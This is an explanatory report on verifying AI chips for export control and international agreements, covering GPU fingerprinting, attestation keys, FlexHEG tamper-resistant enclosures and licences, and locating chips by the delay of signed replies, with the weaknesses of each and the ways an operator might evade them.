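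*Unveiling Privacy Risks in WebGPU through Hardware-based Device Fingerprinting* (Hohentanner, Kemmerzell and Florschütz, 2025) fingerprints a GPU by how it schedules threads that increment a shared counter. The classifier picked the right device from a pool of 500 with 70 per cent accuracy, compared with 0.2 per cent for guessing. Accuracy remained stable across more than two million fingerprints collected under various device conditions. This is encouraging, but the fingerprints came from devices that run web browsers, not from H200 servers.

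### Tee and Happel's seeded race

In *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification*, Tee and Happel (2026) adapted the counter race to data-centre GPUs. They wanted to be able to identify a chip even if someone with physical access had extracted its secret key.

A tracker needs only one fingerprint per device because the visitor, unlike an operator, is not trying to fake it. If the verifier stored a single fingerprint for each GPU, the operator could record the chip's first answer, move the chip elsewhere and send the recording at every later check. Tee and Happel therefore use a function that takes a random seed as its nonce and produces a different fingerprint for each seed.

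The function runs on all of the GPU's multiprocessors at once and works as follows:

1. The GPU runs a warm-up.
2. In each round, a sequence of pseudorandom numbers derived from the seed selects one thread on each multiprocessor and gives it a delay.
3. After its delay, each selected thread reads a shared counter and adds 1 to it. The hardware lets only one thread do this at a time, so each thread reads a different value.
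4. The function repeats this for many rounds, and at regular intervals it makes the multiprocessors wait for one another.
5. It joins the values from all the multiprocessors into one long list, which is the fingerprint.

Suppose a chip had only three multiprocessors, A, B and C. If B reaches the counter first in the first round, followed by A and then C, B reads 0, A reads 1 and C reads 2. In the next round, C might come first and read 3, followed by A reading 4 and B reading 5. The fingerprint would be A's values (1, 4), then B's (0, 5), then C's (2, 3). On another chip, A might reach the counter slightly before B in the first round, which would swap their first values.

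Tee and Happel compare two fingerprints by subtracting them value by value and adding up the sizes of the differences. The two chips in this example would be 2 apart. Repeated runs on one real chip also differ somewhat, so identification works only if these differences are usually smaller than those between chips. Tee and Happel improved the function by trial and error because NVIDIA does not publish enough about its chips to explain exactly why the races end as they do.

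### The test on 24 H200s

Tee and Happel rented 24 H200s through the cloud marketplace vast.ai. They ran the function ten times on each GPU with each of two seeds, a total of 480 runs of about 2.9 seconds each. For every GPU and seed, they treated eight runs as the registered record and the other two as later checks. They matched each check to the closest registered fingerprint with the same seed, then averaged the results over the possible ways of dividing the runs.

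| Check | Correct GPU identified | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| One run | 98.8% | 97.3% to 99.5% |
| Better match of two runs | 100% | 98.5% to 100% |

The second run helps because a GPU occasionally produces a fingerprint unusually far from its others but rarely does so twice in a row. In a separate test of 8 GPUs with 16 seeds, fingerprints from different seeds were clearly distinct, as the scheme requires.

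The intervals account for chance in a few hundred comparisons, but all of those comparisons involve the same 24 chips, so they are weak evidence about a fleet of 100,000. The test was also easier than a regulator's task. Choosing the closest of 24 records always produces a match, even if the GPU that answered isn't in the registry. A regulator checking one particular chip needs a maximum allowed distance between the answer and that chip's record, and needs to know how often that limit rejects genuine chips and accepts substitutes. Tee and Happel do not report those error rates.

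### Registration before sale and checks after it

Under the proposal, someone runs the function on each GPU with a set of random seeds before it is sold, and records the results. After the sale, a trusted server sends the chip one of those seeds, compares the answer with the record and checks how long the chip took to respond. The server never uses that seed on that chip again.

The number of seeds registered at the factory therefore limits the number of later checks. With eight runs of 2.9 seconds, as in the experiment, registering one seed takes about 23 seconds. Weekly checks for five years would need 260 seeds, or about an hour and 40 minutes of factory time per GPU. Daily checks would need nearly 12 hours. Both are possible for a product as expensive as an H200, but they would add noticeably to the manufacturer's costs.

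The operator can also run the function, so it could try to compute answers in advance. This is impractical if the seeds are unpredictable and numerous enough. There are about 4.3 billion possible 32-bit seeds, and one GPU would need almost 400 years to try them all. Anyone who stole the registry would have the right answers without running the function, so its owner would have to guard it as carefully as a vendor guards its signing keys.

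Chips already in data centres have no fingerprints recorded at the factory. An inspector could establish their model by other means and then record their fingerprints on site. Later matches would show that the same chips were still responding. This might suit a treaty inspector who distrusts the vendor's keys, because the inspector could keep an independent registry.

### Conditions and attacks not yet tested

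The 20 runs on each H200 in the main test add up to about a minute of computing. Tee and Happel have not yet shown whether fingerprints survive years of use, transport, power cycles and temperature changes. They suggest correcting for gradual changes or registering each chip under several conditions. Both would help, but each correction or wider tolerance could also make it easier to pass off a substitute chip. Driver updates and other work on the same GPU might also disturb the race.

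A larger fleet also gives an operator more chips to choose a substitute from. Before moving a chip, the operator could record its responses to many seeds and search thousands of other GPUs for one that behaves similarly. Nobody has measured how often two H200s are similar enough for this to work.

Instead of using a second GPU, an operator might train a program to predict the chip's answers from recorded examples. Researchers have broken simple arbiter PUFs this way. The H200's race involves many more competitors, which may make it harder to predict, but the prediction only needs to fall within the verifier's tolerance. The operator can collect as many examples as time allows because the chip is in the operator's own building.

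Tee and Happel also consider an operator who rewrites the function to run faster or overclocks the chip. The time saved could hide the delay of forwarding the seed to a GPU elsewhere, and normal variation in a 2.9-second run makes any estimate of distance imprecise. They recommend repeated attempts to break the function, ideally with help from people who know the GPU's internal design. They also propose developing many different functions and holding some back, so that an operator who had broken every known function could still face a new one. The held-back functions would need their own registration runs before the chips left the factory.

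### From a match to a capability

A match to a model places the chip in a class of products. If every product in that class has a TPP below 4,800, the match is evidence that the chip's TPP is too, provided that the operator hasn't copied the answer or made a stronger chip imitate a weaker one. Current experiments do not rule out either trick, so rounding fingerprints are better suited to detecting mislabelled hardware than to enforcing a threshold.

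A match to an individual chip is more useful because the verifier can then look up the chip's factory record, as attestation allows through a key, and get both an upper and a lower bound on its compute capability. If an operator had extracted the key, the fingerprint would give the verifier another way to find that record. For now, though, fingerprinting is less reliable than attestation, and nobody has tested it against a determined attacker.

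A failed match is much weaker evidence than a successful one, because ageing or heat might have changed the fingerprint, and an operator can deliberately spoil an answer by changing a few numbers. After a failure, the verifier would have to repeat the test or send an inspector.

Like attestation, even perfect fingerprinting would identify only the chips that respond to the test, so 700 matches would not rule out another 300 GPUs in the next building.

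## Physical access to the chip, and designs meant to resist it

Attestation works only while nobody can copy the secret key out of the GPU. An operator with physical access can try to extract it, and whether this succeeds depends on which attacks the chip's designers planned for.

### The attacks NVIDIA plans for

A threat model lists the attacks that a product is and is not meant to withstand. *NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs* (Nertney and Mandakolathur, 2025) gives NVIDIA's threat model for confidential computing on Hopper, the generation of chips that includes the H100, and on its successor, Blackwell. The model covers software attacks, attempts to restore old software, attacks on the encryption, replayed data and "basic physical attacks", but excludes "sophisticated physical attacks" and denial of service.

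The main example of a basic physical attack is a recording device on the PCIe connection between the host and the GPU. Engineers routinely use such devices to test new hardware. In confidential mode, a recorder captures only encrypted messages, and the GPU detects any message that someone has altered or sent twice. The GPU also closes its debugging port and lets the server's remote-management controller read only basic information about the card's health.

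Nertney and Mandakolathur do not say what separates basic attacks from sophisticated ones. Tee and Happel cite Nertney and Mandakolathur's threat model as evidence that confidential computing is not built to resist advanced attacks by someone with physical access. They warn that such an attacker might be able to extract the keys with specialised laboratory instruments. In 2025, researchers showed that physical access and inexpensive equipment are enough to undermine the attestation of confidential-computing systems.

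NVIDIA's choice makes sense for cloud customers. A hospital that rents an H100 to analyse patient records mainly fears a hacked server, a prying administrator or another tenant. Its cloud provider has little to gain from taking a GPU apart to read one customer's data, and the provider's guards and vetted technicians help keep intruders away from the hardware. But when an export official checks a data centre, the guards and technicians work for the operator under suspicion. The operator can study a chip for months without supervision and ruin several others while learning how to open one.

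Protecting a tenant can conflict with informing a regulator. In full confidential mode, the GPU disables its performance counters, which measure the work it does, because they could reveal what a tenant is running. A regulator would need that information to know how much the chip was computing.

### What an extracted key allows

A verifier recognises a GPU by its key alone. Anyone with a copy of the key can sign reports on an ordinary computer with no GPU. They can include the official's fresh nonce and copy the expected measurements from NVIDIA's published references, and the signature will verify against NVIDIA's certificates. The report then passes every check that a genuine one would.

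The data centre in Malaysia could therefore ship an H100 to another country and leave a cheap server behind to answer challenges in its place. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, call protecting this key the main security issue for remote location checks. The operator could also report the latest firmware while the real chip ran an old release with a known flaw. Relaying the official's challenge to a genuine GPU can achieve similar results, but unlike using a copied key, it requires that GPU to stay online and makes the reply slower.

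Each GPU has its own key, so one extraction provides one false identity. An operator who wanted to fake 700 GPUs would have to extract 700 keys, whereas a software flaw, once found, usually works on every chip. The cost of extraction per chip therefore matters a great deal, as does whether the chip survives, because an operator who destroys an H100 to get its key no longer has that H100 to ship abroad. NVIDIA can revoke the certificate of a stolen key, but signatures made with the copy look the same as the chip's own, so the company would have to learn of the theft another way.

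### From operating licences to FlexHEG

Two American think-tank papers from January 2024 developed proposals to build governance functions into AI chips. Aarne, Fist and Withers wrote *Secure, Governable Chips* for the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), and Kulp and colleagues wrote *Hardware-Enabled Governance Mechanisms* for the research organisation RAND. The RAND paper's subtitle gives its aim as exempting items that would otherwise fall under 3A090, the export-control entry that uses TPP.

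The CNAS paper introduced the "operating licence", a permission a chip needs to keep working, and the RAND paper called a similar mechanism "offline licensing". The RAND paper also proposed the "fixed set", a small group of chips that can exchange data quickly with one another but not with outside chips. A buyer could use one group for modest tasks but could not combine many to train a large model.

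David Dalrymple proposed more ambitious chips that would automatically enforce rules agreed on by several countries, have no software bugs, resist all tampering and never report to any authority. With a commission from ARIA, a British government agency that funds research, he and three co-authors developed the idea into a design called the flexible hardware-enabled guarantee, or FlexHEG. In the first part of their report, *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute*, Petrie, Aarne and colleagues (2025) concluded that important parts of the original vision were probably infeasible, technically and politically, at least for early versions. They expected early devices to need occasional physical inspections, and therefore a register of their owners and locations.

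Engineers have built and tested some components. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) mentions a prototype that measures a chip's power consumption at high resolution. It also describes work by two companies, Mithril Security and EQTY Lab, on using the keys in existing processors and GPUs to sign records of how a model was trained. According to Petrie and colleagues, another prototype uses confidential computing to test an AI model without revealing the model to the tester or the test to the developer.

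NVIDIA has extended confidential computing to larger groups of GPUs. On Hopper, a customer can use eight GPUs together, but the NVLink traffic between them is unencrypted. Blackwell encrypts that traffic, and NVIDIA's *Confidential AI Solutions* advertises protection across a rack of 72 GPUs for the newer Vera Rubin generation. None of these projects combines a sealed enclosure with a processor that both sides of an agreement can inspect, as FlexHEG requires.

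### The processor and the enclosure

FlexHEG has two main parts. The guarantee processor is a small, secure chip that monitors the AI chip's activity and checks it against a set of rules. The secure enclosure surrounds both chips and protects them from tampering. Several AI chips could share one guarantee processor and one enclosure.

In the version that Petrie and Aarne favour, all data and instructions for the AI chip pass through the guarantee processor, which can record or block them, so it does not have to rely on the AI chip's reports of its own work. They suggest putting the processor in the network card that connects a server's GPUs to the rest of the data centre, because operators can replace that card without redesigning the GPU. However, traffic between GPUs inside the same server does not pass through the network card. The card could read the GPU's memory over PCIe, but an attacker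 might falsify what it reads, and NVIDIA's current confidential mode blocks such access by other companies' devices.

The processor could also repeat a sample of the AI chip's calculations. Petrie and Aarne want it to be fast enough to match one of the 192 multiprocessors on a Blackwell chip, which requires only about half a per cent of that chip's computing power.

The enclosure can work in several ways:

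- A tamper-evident enclosure shows an inspector that someone has opened it. It can use seals and cameras like those that monitor nuclear material, and it probably needs no battery.
- A tamper-responsive enclosure detects the attempt itself, for example through a fine conductive mesh whose electrical properties change when someone cuts or drills it. It then erases the secret keys and can also permanently disable the AI chip. A battery keeps the sensors running when the server is off.
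- A third design derives the key from measurements of the enclosure, so that damaging the enclosure also destroys the key. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) recommends exploring this option because it would avoid the complication of a battery.

The last two designs directly address key extraction, since an attacker would have to get through the enclosure without losing the key inside.

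Rival governments would also need to trust the guarantee processor. Petrie and Aarne propose publishing its design and rules, then scanning randomly chosen processors to confirm that the factory followed the design. Three processors from different manufacturers could also run the same checks and decide by majority vote. The device would accept new rules only if the parties named in advance had signed them. Publishing the AI chip's design would be hard because it contains the vendor's trade secrets.

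### Attesting to capability, capping it and licensing it

With FlexHEG, a factory could record which chip model it had sealed in the same enclosure as each guarantee processor. The official could then look up that model's TPP, and the operator could not move the guarantee processor to a weaker chip without breaking the enclosure.

FlexHEG could also show how much of that capability an operator had used. Petrie and colleagues describe a system of signed receipts:

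1. Each guarantee processor counts the operations that go into a result, such as part of a language model.
2. It signs a receipt for that number and sends it with the result to the next chip.
3. The next guarantee processor adds its own operations to the count.
4. The last one signs a short statement, such as that training the model took fewer than a stated number of operations.

The official would see only the final statement, so the model's design would stay secret. The guarantee processor could also certify that a chip had been idle, which a timed test cannot show. Together, the receipts and certified idle time could account for a data centre's full capacity. The system would still need safeguards against double counting and operators who disguise the results of outside computing as training data.

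The guarantee processor could use the same receipts to enforce a cap by blocking any operation that would take a training run over the limit. A cap could also restrict the number of connected chips or slow a chip down. Slowing a chip reversibly would presumably leave its legal TPP unchanged, so export rules would need a special exemption for capped chips. The RAND paper set out to make such an exemption possible.

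A licence is a file, signed by the regulator for a particular chip, that allows the chip to run for, say, three months or a fixed number of operations. When the licence runs out, the chip stops or falls back to a restricted mode. The operator controls every message that reaches the chip, so it could block a remote "stop" command, but it gains nothing by blocking a new licence. The operator can deliver the file on a physical drive, so the chip does not need an internet connection.

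Each licence can also state the oldest software version the chip may run. NVIDIA's faulty RTX 3060 driver would then have stopped working once the last licence that allowed it expired. Shorter licence periods block faulty software sooner, but honest operators must renew more often.

Existing chips might be able to enforce licences after a firmware update. Scher and Thiergart consider such enforcement very unlikely to withstand an attack by a state, though they think security cameras or other ways of detecting tampering could strengthen it.

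### Development times

Estimates of how long this would take vary because they cover different parts of the work.

| Step | Estimated time | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Design and test one version of FlexHEG that could then be fitted to existing chips | Under 2 years | Scher and Thiergart |
| Operating licences through firmware on current chips | 1 to 3 years | Scher and Thiergart |
| Tamper-responsive protection | 1 to 5 years | Scher and Thiergart |
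| Tamper-evident enclosure ready for deployment | 1 to 3 years | Petrie and Aarne |
| FlexHEG deployed by firmware update or added parts, if integration is easy | 2 to 4 years | Petrie and Aarne |
| Chips with built-in FlexHEG replace older chips in frontier AI development | 3.7 to 7.9 years | Petrie and Aarne |

For the last estimate, Petrie and Aarne allow one to four years to add FlexHEG to all leading chip designs, then another 2.7 to 3.9 years for the previous generation to become obsolete for frontier work. The second range is based on figures from the research institute Epoch AI. The total is counted from when a manufacturer begins working on the change.

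Petrie and Aarne wanted FlexHEG ready for large-scale use by 2027, in time for the many large data centres that companies planned to build between 2025 and 2030. A development time of two to four years from their April 2025 report would make it ready between 2027 and 2029, but only if a major project had started immediately. They describe a project costing $10 million to $100 million. Designing the guarantee processor alone would take an estimated 10 to 40 person-years.

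### Six layers of evidence

Baker and colleagues compare security features inside the chip with five other ways of verifying an international agreement. They argue that a full version of any of them could verify compliance by itself. Using several together would give states some protection if one failed.

| Layer | Source of evidence | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| On-chip features | The chip's own secure start-up and confidential computing | Unsolved technical problems and severe security challenges |
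| Network taps | Data passing between chips | The strongest versions need redesigned hardware beside the chip |
| Analog sensors | Power use and other physical measurements | Probably needs separate trusted computers for analysis |
| Whistleblower programmes | Employees who come forward | Depends on how many accomplices there are and how loyal they are |
| Interviews | Employees' answers to inspectors | Accomplices may lie without detection |
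| National intelligence | Informants, hacking and intercepted signals | Other countries cannot easily check the findings |

Baker and colleagues write that the on-chip layer offers the most detailed view of a chip's activity and might eventually leave the smallest margin of error. But they consider its security problems severe and warn that states might have to replace insecure chips altogether.

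One of those problems is "untrusted suppliers", chip designers or manufacturers that a government suspects of working for its rival. The risk goes beyond the vendor's signing keys. A supplier could hide a circuit that makes the chip report false measurements even when the signature, firmware and enclosure are all in order. Inspectors could scan a chip's physical layout and compare it with the design files, but Baker and colleagues list doing this reliably among the unsolved research problems.

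Checks outside the chip avoid this problem because they do not depend on what the chip reports. They use a separate, much simpler device, which both sides would examine before attaching it. A network tap, for example, records the data that chips exchange. Analysts would then check whether the declared work would have produced that traffic, using a small cluster of computers that both sides trust. Baker and colleagues include FlexHEG in this layer, although Petrie and Aarne also describe versions built into the AI chip.

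Power meters could help detect chips that never answer a challenge. Scher and Thiergart put the power draw of 100,000 H100s at about 130 megawatts, or 1.3 kilowatts per chip, including the servers. The 700 declared chips in the Malaysian data centre would therefore draw about 0.9 megawatts. Another 300 running at full load in the same building would add about 0.4 megawatts, which a meter on the building's supply should detect. Comparing measured power with expected power is harder when a building mixes old and new chips, or AI chips with other computers. The meter also can't detect chips that are switched off or in another building.

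### The case for protected hardware and the objections

Supporters of protected hardware argue mainly that it makes cheating more laborious. An operator can copy an altered driver to thousands of machines in minutes, but it has to open enclosures one at a time. Petrie and Aarne acknowledge that people have apparently defeated some Cold War seals, but they think an operator would struggle to tamper with a large share of a data centre's chips unnoticed, especially if it had to get past several kinds of seals and sensors.

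Early detection is the other main benefit. In a simple model of an AI race, Petrie and colleagues found that an agreement could hold if cheating gave a state no more than a 75 per cent chance of winning. The states would also have to put the risk of catastrophe from an uncoordinated race at 10 per cent or more, and value winning at less than about one and a half times the existing balance of power. In rough terms, if keeping the agreement is worth 1 and both defeat and catastrophe are worth nothing, cheating at these limits is worth about 0.75 × 0.9 × 1.5, or 1.01, so a state has almost no reason to prefer it. Faster detection lowers the chance that cheating leads to a win, which makes cheating worth less than keeping the agreement. The result depends heavily on how dangerous governments believe the race to be.

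It is much less certain how well the enclosures would work. The strictest level of FIPS 140, the US security standard for cryptographic hardware, covers tamper-responsive enclosures. Petrie and Aarne found only four devices certified at that level, from IBM and Private Machines. Nobody has publicly broken these devices, though researchers have broken an older IBM one. Petrie and Aarne still think states can probably defeat the best current enclosures, and they cannot estimate what this would cost per device. If the cost were low, the argument that cheating becomes expensive would not hold for the states that are most important for such a treaty to bind.

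AI chips are also harder to seal than small cryptographic devices. NVIDIA's B200 gives off up to 1,200 watts of heat, so air or liquid must flow through the enclosure or carry heat across its wall. Fast data connections must cross the wall too. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (2024) identifies both as challenges for tamper-proof enclosures and calls for more research to increase confidence in protections for AI hardware.

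The added parts can fail as well. A false alarm could erase a working chip's keys or destroy the chip. Technicians regularly replace faulty components, but for security they should not be able to open a sealed enclosure. A large enclosure could contain spare chips to replace broken ones, but an attacker who opened it would reach many chips at once. Petrie and Aarne suggest that operators might ordinarily accept an added cost of 1 or 2 per cent, and perhaps 5 per cent if regulations required it.

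Licences create another risk, because whoever issues them can shut down other people's computers by refusing renewals. Petrie and colleagues acknowledge a significant potential for abuse and suggest requiring several states to approve the rules. They also propose a basic set of permitted uses that nobody could revoke. But regulators could not force users to update this set, so a security flaw in it might never be fixed.

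Millions of AI chips already in use have none of these protections. According to *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025), a state could stockpile such chips while they were still legal, or secretly manufacture new ones without the mechanism, and build powerful clusters from them. Petrie and colleagues propose monitoring chip factories and registering all powerful AI chips to make this harder. Inspectors could also fit guarantee processors and enclosures to existing chips, but only if they knew where the chips were and the owners gave them access.

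## Locating a chip by the delay of its replies

An H100's total processing performance (TPP) is about 15,800, and no plausible measurement error would bring it under the main export threshold of 4,800. Whether a company may have a chip this powerful depends largely on which country the chip is in. A smuggler who moves an H100 from Singapore to China does not need to disguise it as a weaker chip if the exporter and the regulator believe it is still in Singapore.

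*Location Verification for AI Chips*, a 2024 report from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, compares three ways of locating a chip. Satellite positioning can be accurate to a few metres, but its signals may not reach inside a data centre, and researchers have faked them with equipment costing about $200. Locations based on phone masts, wifi networks or internet addresses are also easy to fake. The third approach measures how long the chip takes to answer a message. It is much less precise, but an operator cannot make a signal travel faster than light.

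### The exchange with a landmark server

A landmark server is a trusted computer at a known place that times a chip's replies. One check works like this:

1. The landmark sends a nonce to the chip and starts its clock.
2. The nonce passes through the data centre's network and the host to the chip.
3. The chip signs the nonce with its secret key.
4. The signature travels back, and the landmark stops its clock when it arrives.
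5. The landmark checks the signature against the chip's certificate. It can do this slowly, because the clock has already stopped.
6. Other landmarks repeat the exchange, and the verifier combines their results.

An ordinary ping, a short test message for measuring network delay, has no signature, so any machine along the route can answer it. The operator could place a small computer next to the landmark to reply for a chip thousands of kilometres away. *Secure Client and Server Geolocation over the Internet* (2018) warns that pings do not protect the integrity of timing measurements. Scott Best of the chip company Rambus, quoted in Semiconductor Engineering's *Location Verification Becomes Much Bigger Concern For Chips*, thinks authenticated connections can solve the problem.

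The signature also makes relaying much harder to hide. Without timing, an operator can forward an attestation challenge to a genuine GPU anywhere in the world. If the landmark accepts only replies signed with one particular chip's key, the challenge has to reach that chip and return, and the landmark measures the full round-trip time. The measurement doesn't rely on a clock in the chip or on the operator's clocks.

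### From milliseconds to kilometres

Let R be the round-trip time and v the fastest speed at which the signal could have travelled. The signal covered the distance d between landmark and chip twice, so:

d ≤ v × R / 2

Light in optical fibre travels about 200 km per millisecond, two-thirds of its speed in a vacuum. The chip can therefore be at most 100 km from the verifier for each millisecond of round-trip delay. A stricter verifier would use the speed in a vacuum, about 300 km per millisecond, and raise this limit to 150 km to allow for an operator who sends the signal by radio or laser for part of the way.

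Suppose an operator declares that an H100 is in Singapore but keeps it near Hong Kong, about 2,600 km away. A landmark in Singapore sends the chip a nonce to sign. The signal needs at least 13 milliseconds to reach Hong Kong through fibre and another 13 to return, so a reply over fibre would take at least about 26 milliseconds, even with a perfectly straight cable and a chip that signs instantly. A chip in Singapore could answer within a few milliseconds.

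The same calculation gives the shortest possible round trip between other pairs of places. IAPS mentions the last three pairs as cases where a permitted location is close to a restricted one, or where two countries' data centres are close together.

| Places | Distance | Minimum over fibre | Minimum in a vacuum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Singapore and Hong Kong | 2,600 km | 26 ms | 17.3 ms |
| Osaka and Shanghai | 1,360 km | 13.6 ms | 9.1 ms |
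| Seoul and Qingdao | 600 km | 6 ms | 4 ms |
| Singapore and Kuala Lumpur | 300 km | 3 ms | 2 ms |
| Gdansk and Kaliningrad | 100 km | 1 ms | 0.7 ms |

To rule out a whole country, the verifier must base the delay limit on that country's nearest point. The Chinese island of Hainan is about 2,000 km from Singapore, so a reply must arrive in under 20 milliseconds to exclude it, or in under about 13 by the strict bound.

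The landmark has to be fairly close to the chip. A message from Washington to Malaysia and back takes about a quarter of a second, which shows only that the chip is within 25,000 km. No two places on Earth are more than about 20,000 km apart, so the official in Washington would learn nothing about the chip's location by timing replies from the Malaysian data centre.

Each landmark's measurement places the chip within a circle on the map, so the chip must be where the circles overlap. Suppose the Malaysian data centre replies to a landmark in Kuala Lumpur within 2 milliseconds and to one in Singapore within 2.5. The chip is then within 200 km of Kuala Lumpur and 250 km of Singapore. The overlap covers part of the southern Malay Peninsula and a little of Indonesia across the strait. These measurements rule out China, but they do not show which side of the strait the chip is on.

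### Tokyo, Shanghai and the choice of speed

IAPS illustrates the method with measured internet delays between data centres in Japan and China. In its example, a company declares that a chip is in Tokyo, and the nearest landmark is in Osaka. If the chip is in Tokyo, the one-way delay averages 4.665 milliseconds. At the speed of light in fibre, the chip can then be at most 933 km from Osaka, which rules out Shanghai. If the company has resold the chip to a buyer in Shanghai, the delay averages 24.24 milliseconds, which allows a distance of up to 4,848 km. IAPS concludes that the verifier then cannot rule out China and should investigate.

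The strict bound of 300 km per millisecond changes the first result. The Tokyo chip's delay then allows about 1,400 km, and Shanghai is about 1,360 km from Osaka, so an honest company would narrowly fail the check. After some experiments with real delays, IAPS expected the strict bound to cause such failures quite often, perhaps in more than half of all cases.

The verifier can avoid most of these failures by adding a landmark in Tokyo. The strict bound causes few problems when landmarks are close to the chips they check and restricted territory is far away. If a chip in Singapore answers a local landmark in 5 milliseconds, even the strict bound places it within 750 km of the landmark, which is far from China. But near Kaliningrad, a Russian territory on the Baltic, either bound leaves so little time that signing the nonce could use it up.

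### Slow replies

An operator can always delay a reply, for example by holding it back or sending it along a longer route. A slow reply therefore doesn't show where the chip is, though a fast one still shows that it is near the landmark. If the chip near Hong Kong takes 26 milliseconds to answer the landmark in Singapore, the same delay could come from a chip in Singapore on a slow network.

Networks are often slow, and commercial agreements between network companies may route internet traffic far out of its way. IAPS traced a message from Moscow to New York that travelled 11,050 km through St Petersburg, Stockholm, Munich and Helsinki, although the direct distance is about 7,500 km. It also found that the average round trip from Seoul to Shanghai took 356 milliseconds, nearly the same as from Seoul to Bratislava, which is about nine times as far away.

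Some location methods ignore this asymmetry and convert each delay into a likely distance to estimate a single point. An operator can move that point by adding different delays for different landmarks. IAPS cites experiments from 2010 in which such delays shifted the estimate by up to 1,000 km, with a 74 per cent chance of escaping detection. A verifier who uses delays only as upper limits on distance avoids this problem, because extra delay can only enlarge the circles.

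The verifier must also decide what to do about a chip whose circles are too large. IAPS suggests a hard time limit, beyond which the verifier treats the chip's location as unconfirmed. AI Frontiers' *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* (2025) argues that deliberately slowing replies could attract attention by producing a suspiciously wide range of possible locations. The slowing would stand out in a data centre where 690 chips reply in 3 milliseconds and 10 take 40 milliseconds. If all 700 were slow, the verifier would first have to rule out a poor connection. The rule would therefore have to make the operator responsible for providing a connection good enough for the chips to pass.

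### Processing time

The landmark measures travel time plus the time the chip needs to produce its answer. If the processing time is c, then:

R = 2d / v + c

The safest way to handle c is to attribute the whole delay to distance. The circle is then larger than necessary, but it always contains the chip. If signing takes 5 milliseconds, the circle's radius grows by 500 km. This is acceptable for Singapore because, with 2 milliseconds of network delay, the reply still arrives in 7 milliseconds, under the 13-millisecond limit for excluding Hainan by the strict bound.

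The fingerprint function that Tee and Happel tested on H200s takes about 2.9 seconds. Attributing all of that time to distance would give a radius of 290,000 km, more than seven times the Earth's circumference. The verifier therefore has to subtract an expected running time, and any error in that estimate becomes an error in distance. If the operator can finish the run 1 per cent faster than expected, it saves 29 milliseconds, enough to hide about 2,900 km, so an H200 in Hong Kong could appear to be in Singapore.

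The verifier would need to know the function's fastest possible running time to within 3 milliseconds, or about 0.1 per cent, to keep the location error below 300 km. The current function is too slow to locate a chip reliably.

Combining a quick signature with a slow fingerprint doesn't solve the problem. An operator with an extracted key could have a server in Singapore sign the nonce immediately, then forward the fingerprint request to the real chip in Hong Kong. Forwarding would add 26 milliseconds, less than 1 per cent of the fingerprint's running time.

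Signing is much faster than fingerprinting, but the timed step should still contain as little work as possible. A location check only needs the chip to sign the nonce, and the verifier can request a full attestation report afterwards.

In 1993, the cryptographers Stefan Brands and David Chaum proposed removing even the signature from the timed step. The chip first commits to a list of secret random bits by sending a hash of them. The landmark then sends one bit at a time, and the chip immediately answers each with a bit that depends on the landmark's bit and the next secret bit. Afterwards the chip reveals its list and signs the whole exchange. A computer near the landmark that doesn't know the secret bits has a one in two chance of guessing each answer, so its chance of guessing all the answers in 20 rounds is about one in a million. AI chips would presumably need new firmware for this,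 and the messages would still take time to pass through the host.

### The H100 prototype and other measurements

Avellar and Grunewald report that engineers have prototyped a rudimentary version of delay-based location on NVIDIA's H100. Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* adds that the demonstration used servers from Google Cloud Run, a commercial service for running programs on Google's computers. The prototype is evidence that an H100 can take part in the exchange. Neither account gives distances, delays or error rates, so they do not show how accurately a verifier can locate the chip or how well the method resists deception. NVIDIA has since developed its own service on the same principle.

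*Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation*, the source of the earlier memory-timing test for recognising a GPU, gives more detailed figures from tests on rented GPUs. Faruk and Taylan Alpay checked the declared locations of three machines against delays to public measurement points. They calculated the circles from the speed of light in fibre and counted a location as false if it lay outside any of them.

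| Machine | Measurement points that answered | Result |
|---|---|---|
| GPU declared in Sofia | 30 | Tightest circle 3,168 km in radius |
| V100 | 167 | Within 270 km of the declared site |
| B200 | 169 | Within 44 km of the declared site |

The precision of this method depends mainly on how close the chip is to the nearest measurement point. For the B200, the nearest point received a reply in 0.79 milliseconds, which by itself limits the distance to 79 km. The smallest circle for the V100 had a radius of 298 km. The Sofia test excluded cities such as New York, Mumbai and Tokyo, but it accepted Reykjavik as a possible location. The Alpays needed other evidence to determine where the machine was, including the fact that a Bulgarian network company connected it.

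Both of the tighter tests used RIPE Atlas, a worldwide network of small measurement devices hosted by volunteers. One of the 169 devices in the B200 test reported a reply in under a millisecond, which is physically impossible from its distant registered position. The Alpays attribute this to a wrongly registered position. They kept the largest set of measurements that agreed with one another and discarded the one from this device.

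These tests timed replies from the rented server, not signatures from the GPU, so an operator could put an ordinary server at the declared site and connect it to a GPU elsewhere. The Alpays argue that their memory-timing fingerprint prevents this, because a substitute GPU would have a different fingerprint. But the landmarks do not time the fingerprint, so the genuine GPU could produce it at another site. The paper presents the certificate as a check on cooperative hosts. The tests show how accurately a server can be located over the internet when nobody interferes.

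Other estimates are broadly similar. IAPS gives a range of about 10 to 1,000 km for delay-based methods, and cites a 2023 algorithm with a median error under 10 km where landmarks are plentiful and well placed. But a median reveals little about the worst cases, which are the ones that would produce false accusations. The Center for AI Safety, which campaigns for a US bill to require location checks, puts the precision at about 50 miles (80 km). The B200 result shows that this precision is possible near a measurement point, but the V100 result shows that it is not yet possible everywhere. An NVIDIA official quoted in The Standard's *Nvidia builds location verification tech that could help fight chip smuggling* made the more modest claim that the company's service would match other internet-based location services.

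### What it would cost

Avellar and Grunewald estimate that developing the firmware would cost under $1 million and that a landmark network would cost $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year. The network estimate matches the figures that Transformer attributes to IAPS, which are 100 to 500 servers at roughly $25,000 each per year. AI Frontiers mentions research suggesting that fewer than 500 landmarks would give good accuracy worldwide.

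IAPS had been more optimistic in its 2024 report. It expected that several dozen landmarks at most would be enough, and very tentatively estimated that each server would cost $1,500 to $3,000 to set up and $2,000 to $6,500 a year to run. At those prices, 50 landmarks would cost between $100,000 and $325,000 a year to run. IAPS thought the whole system would probably cost less than $1 million to set up and maintain for several years.

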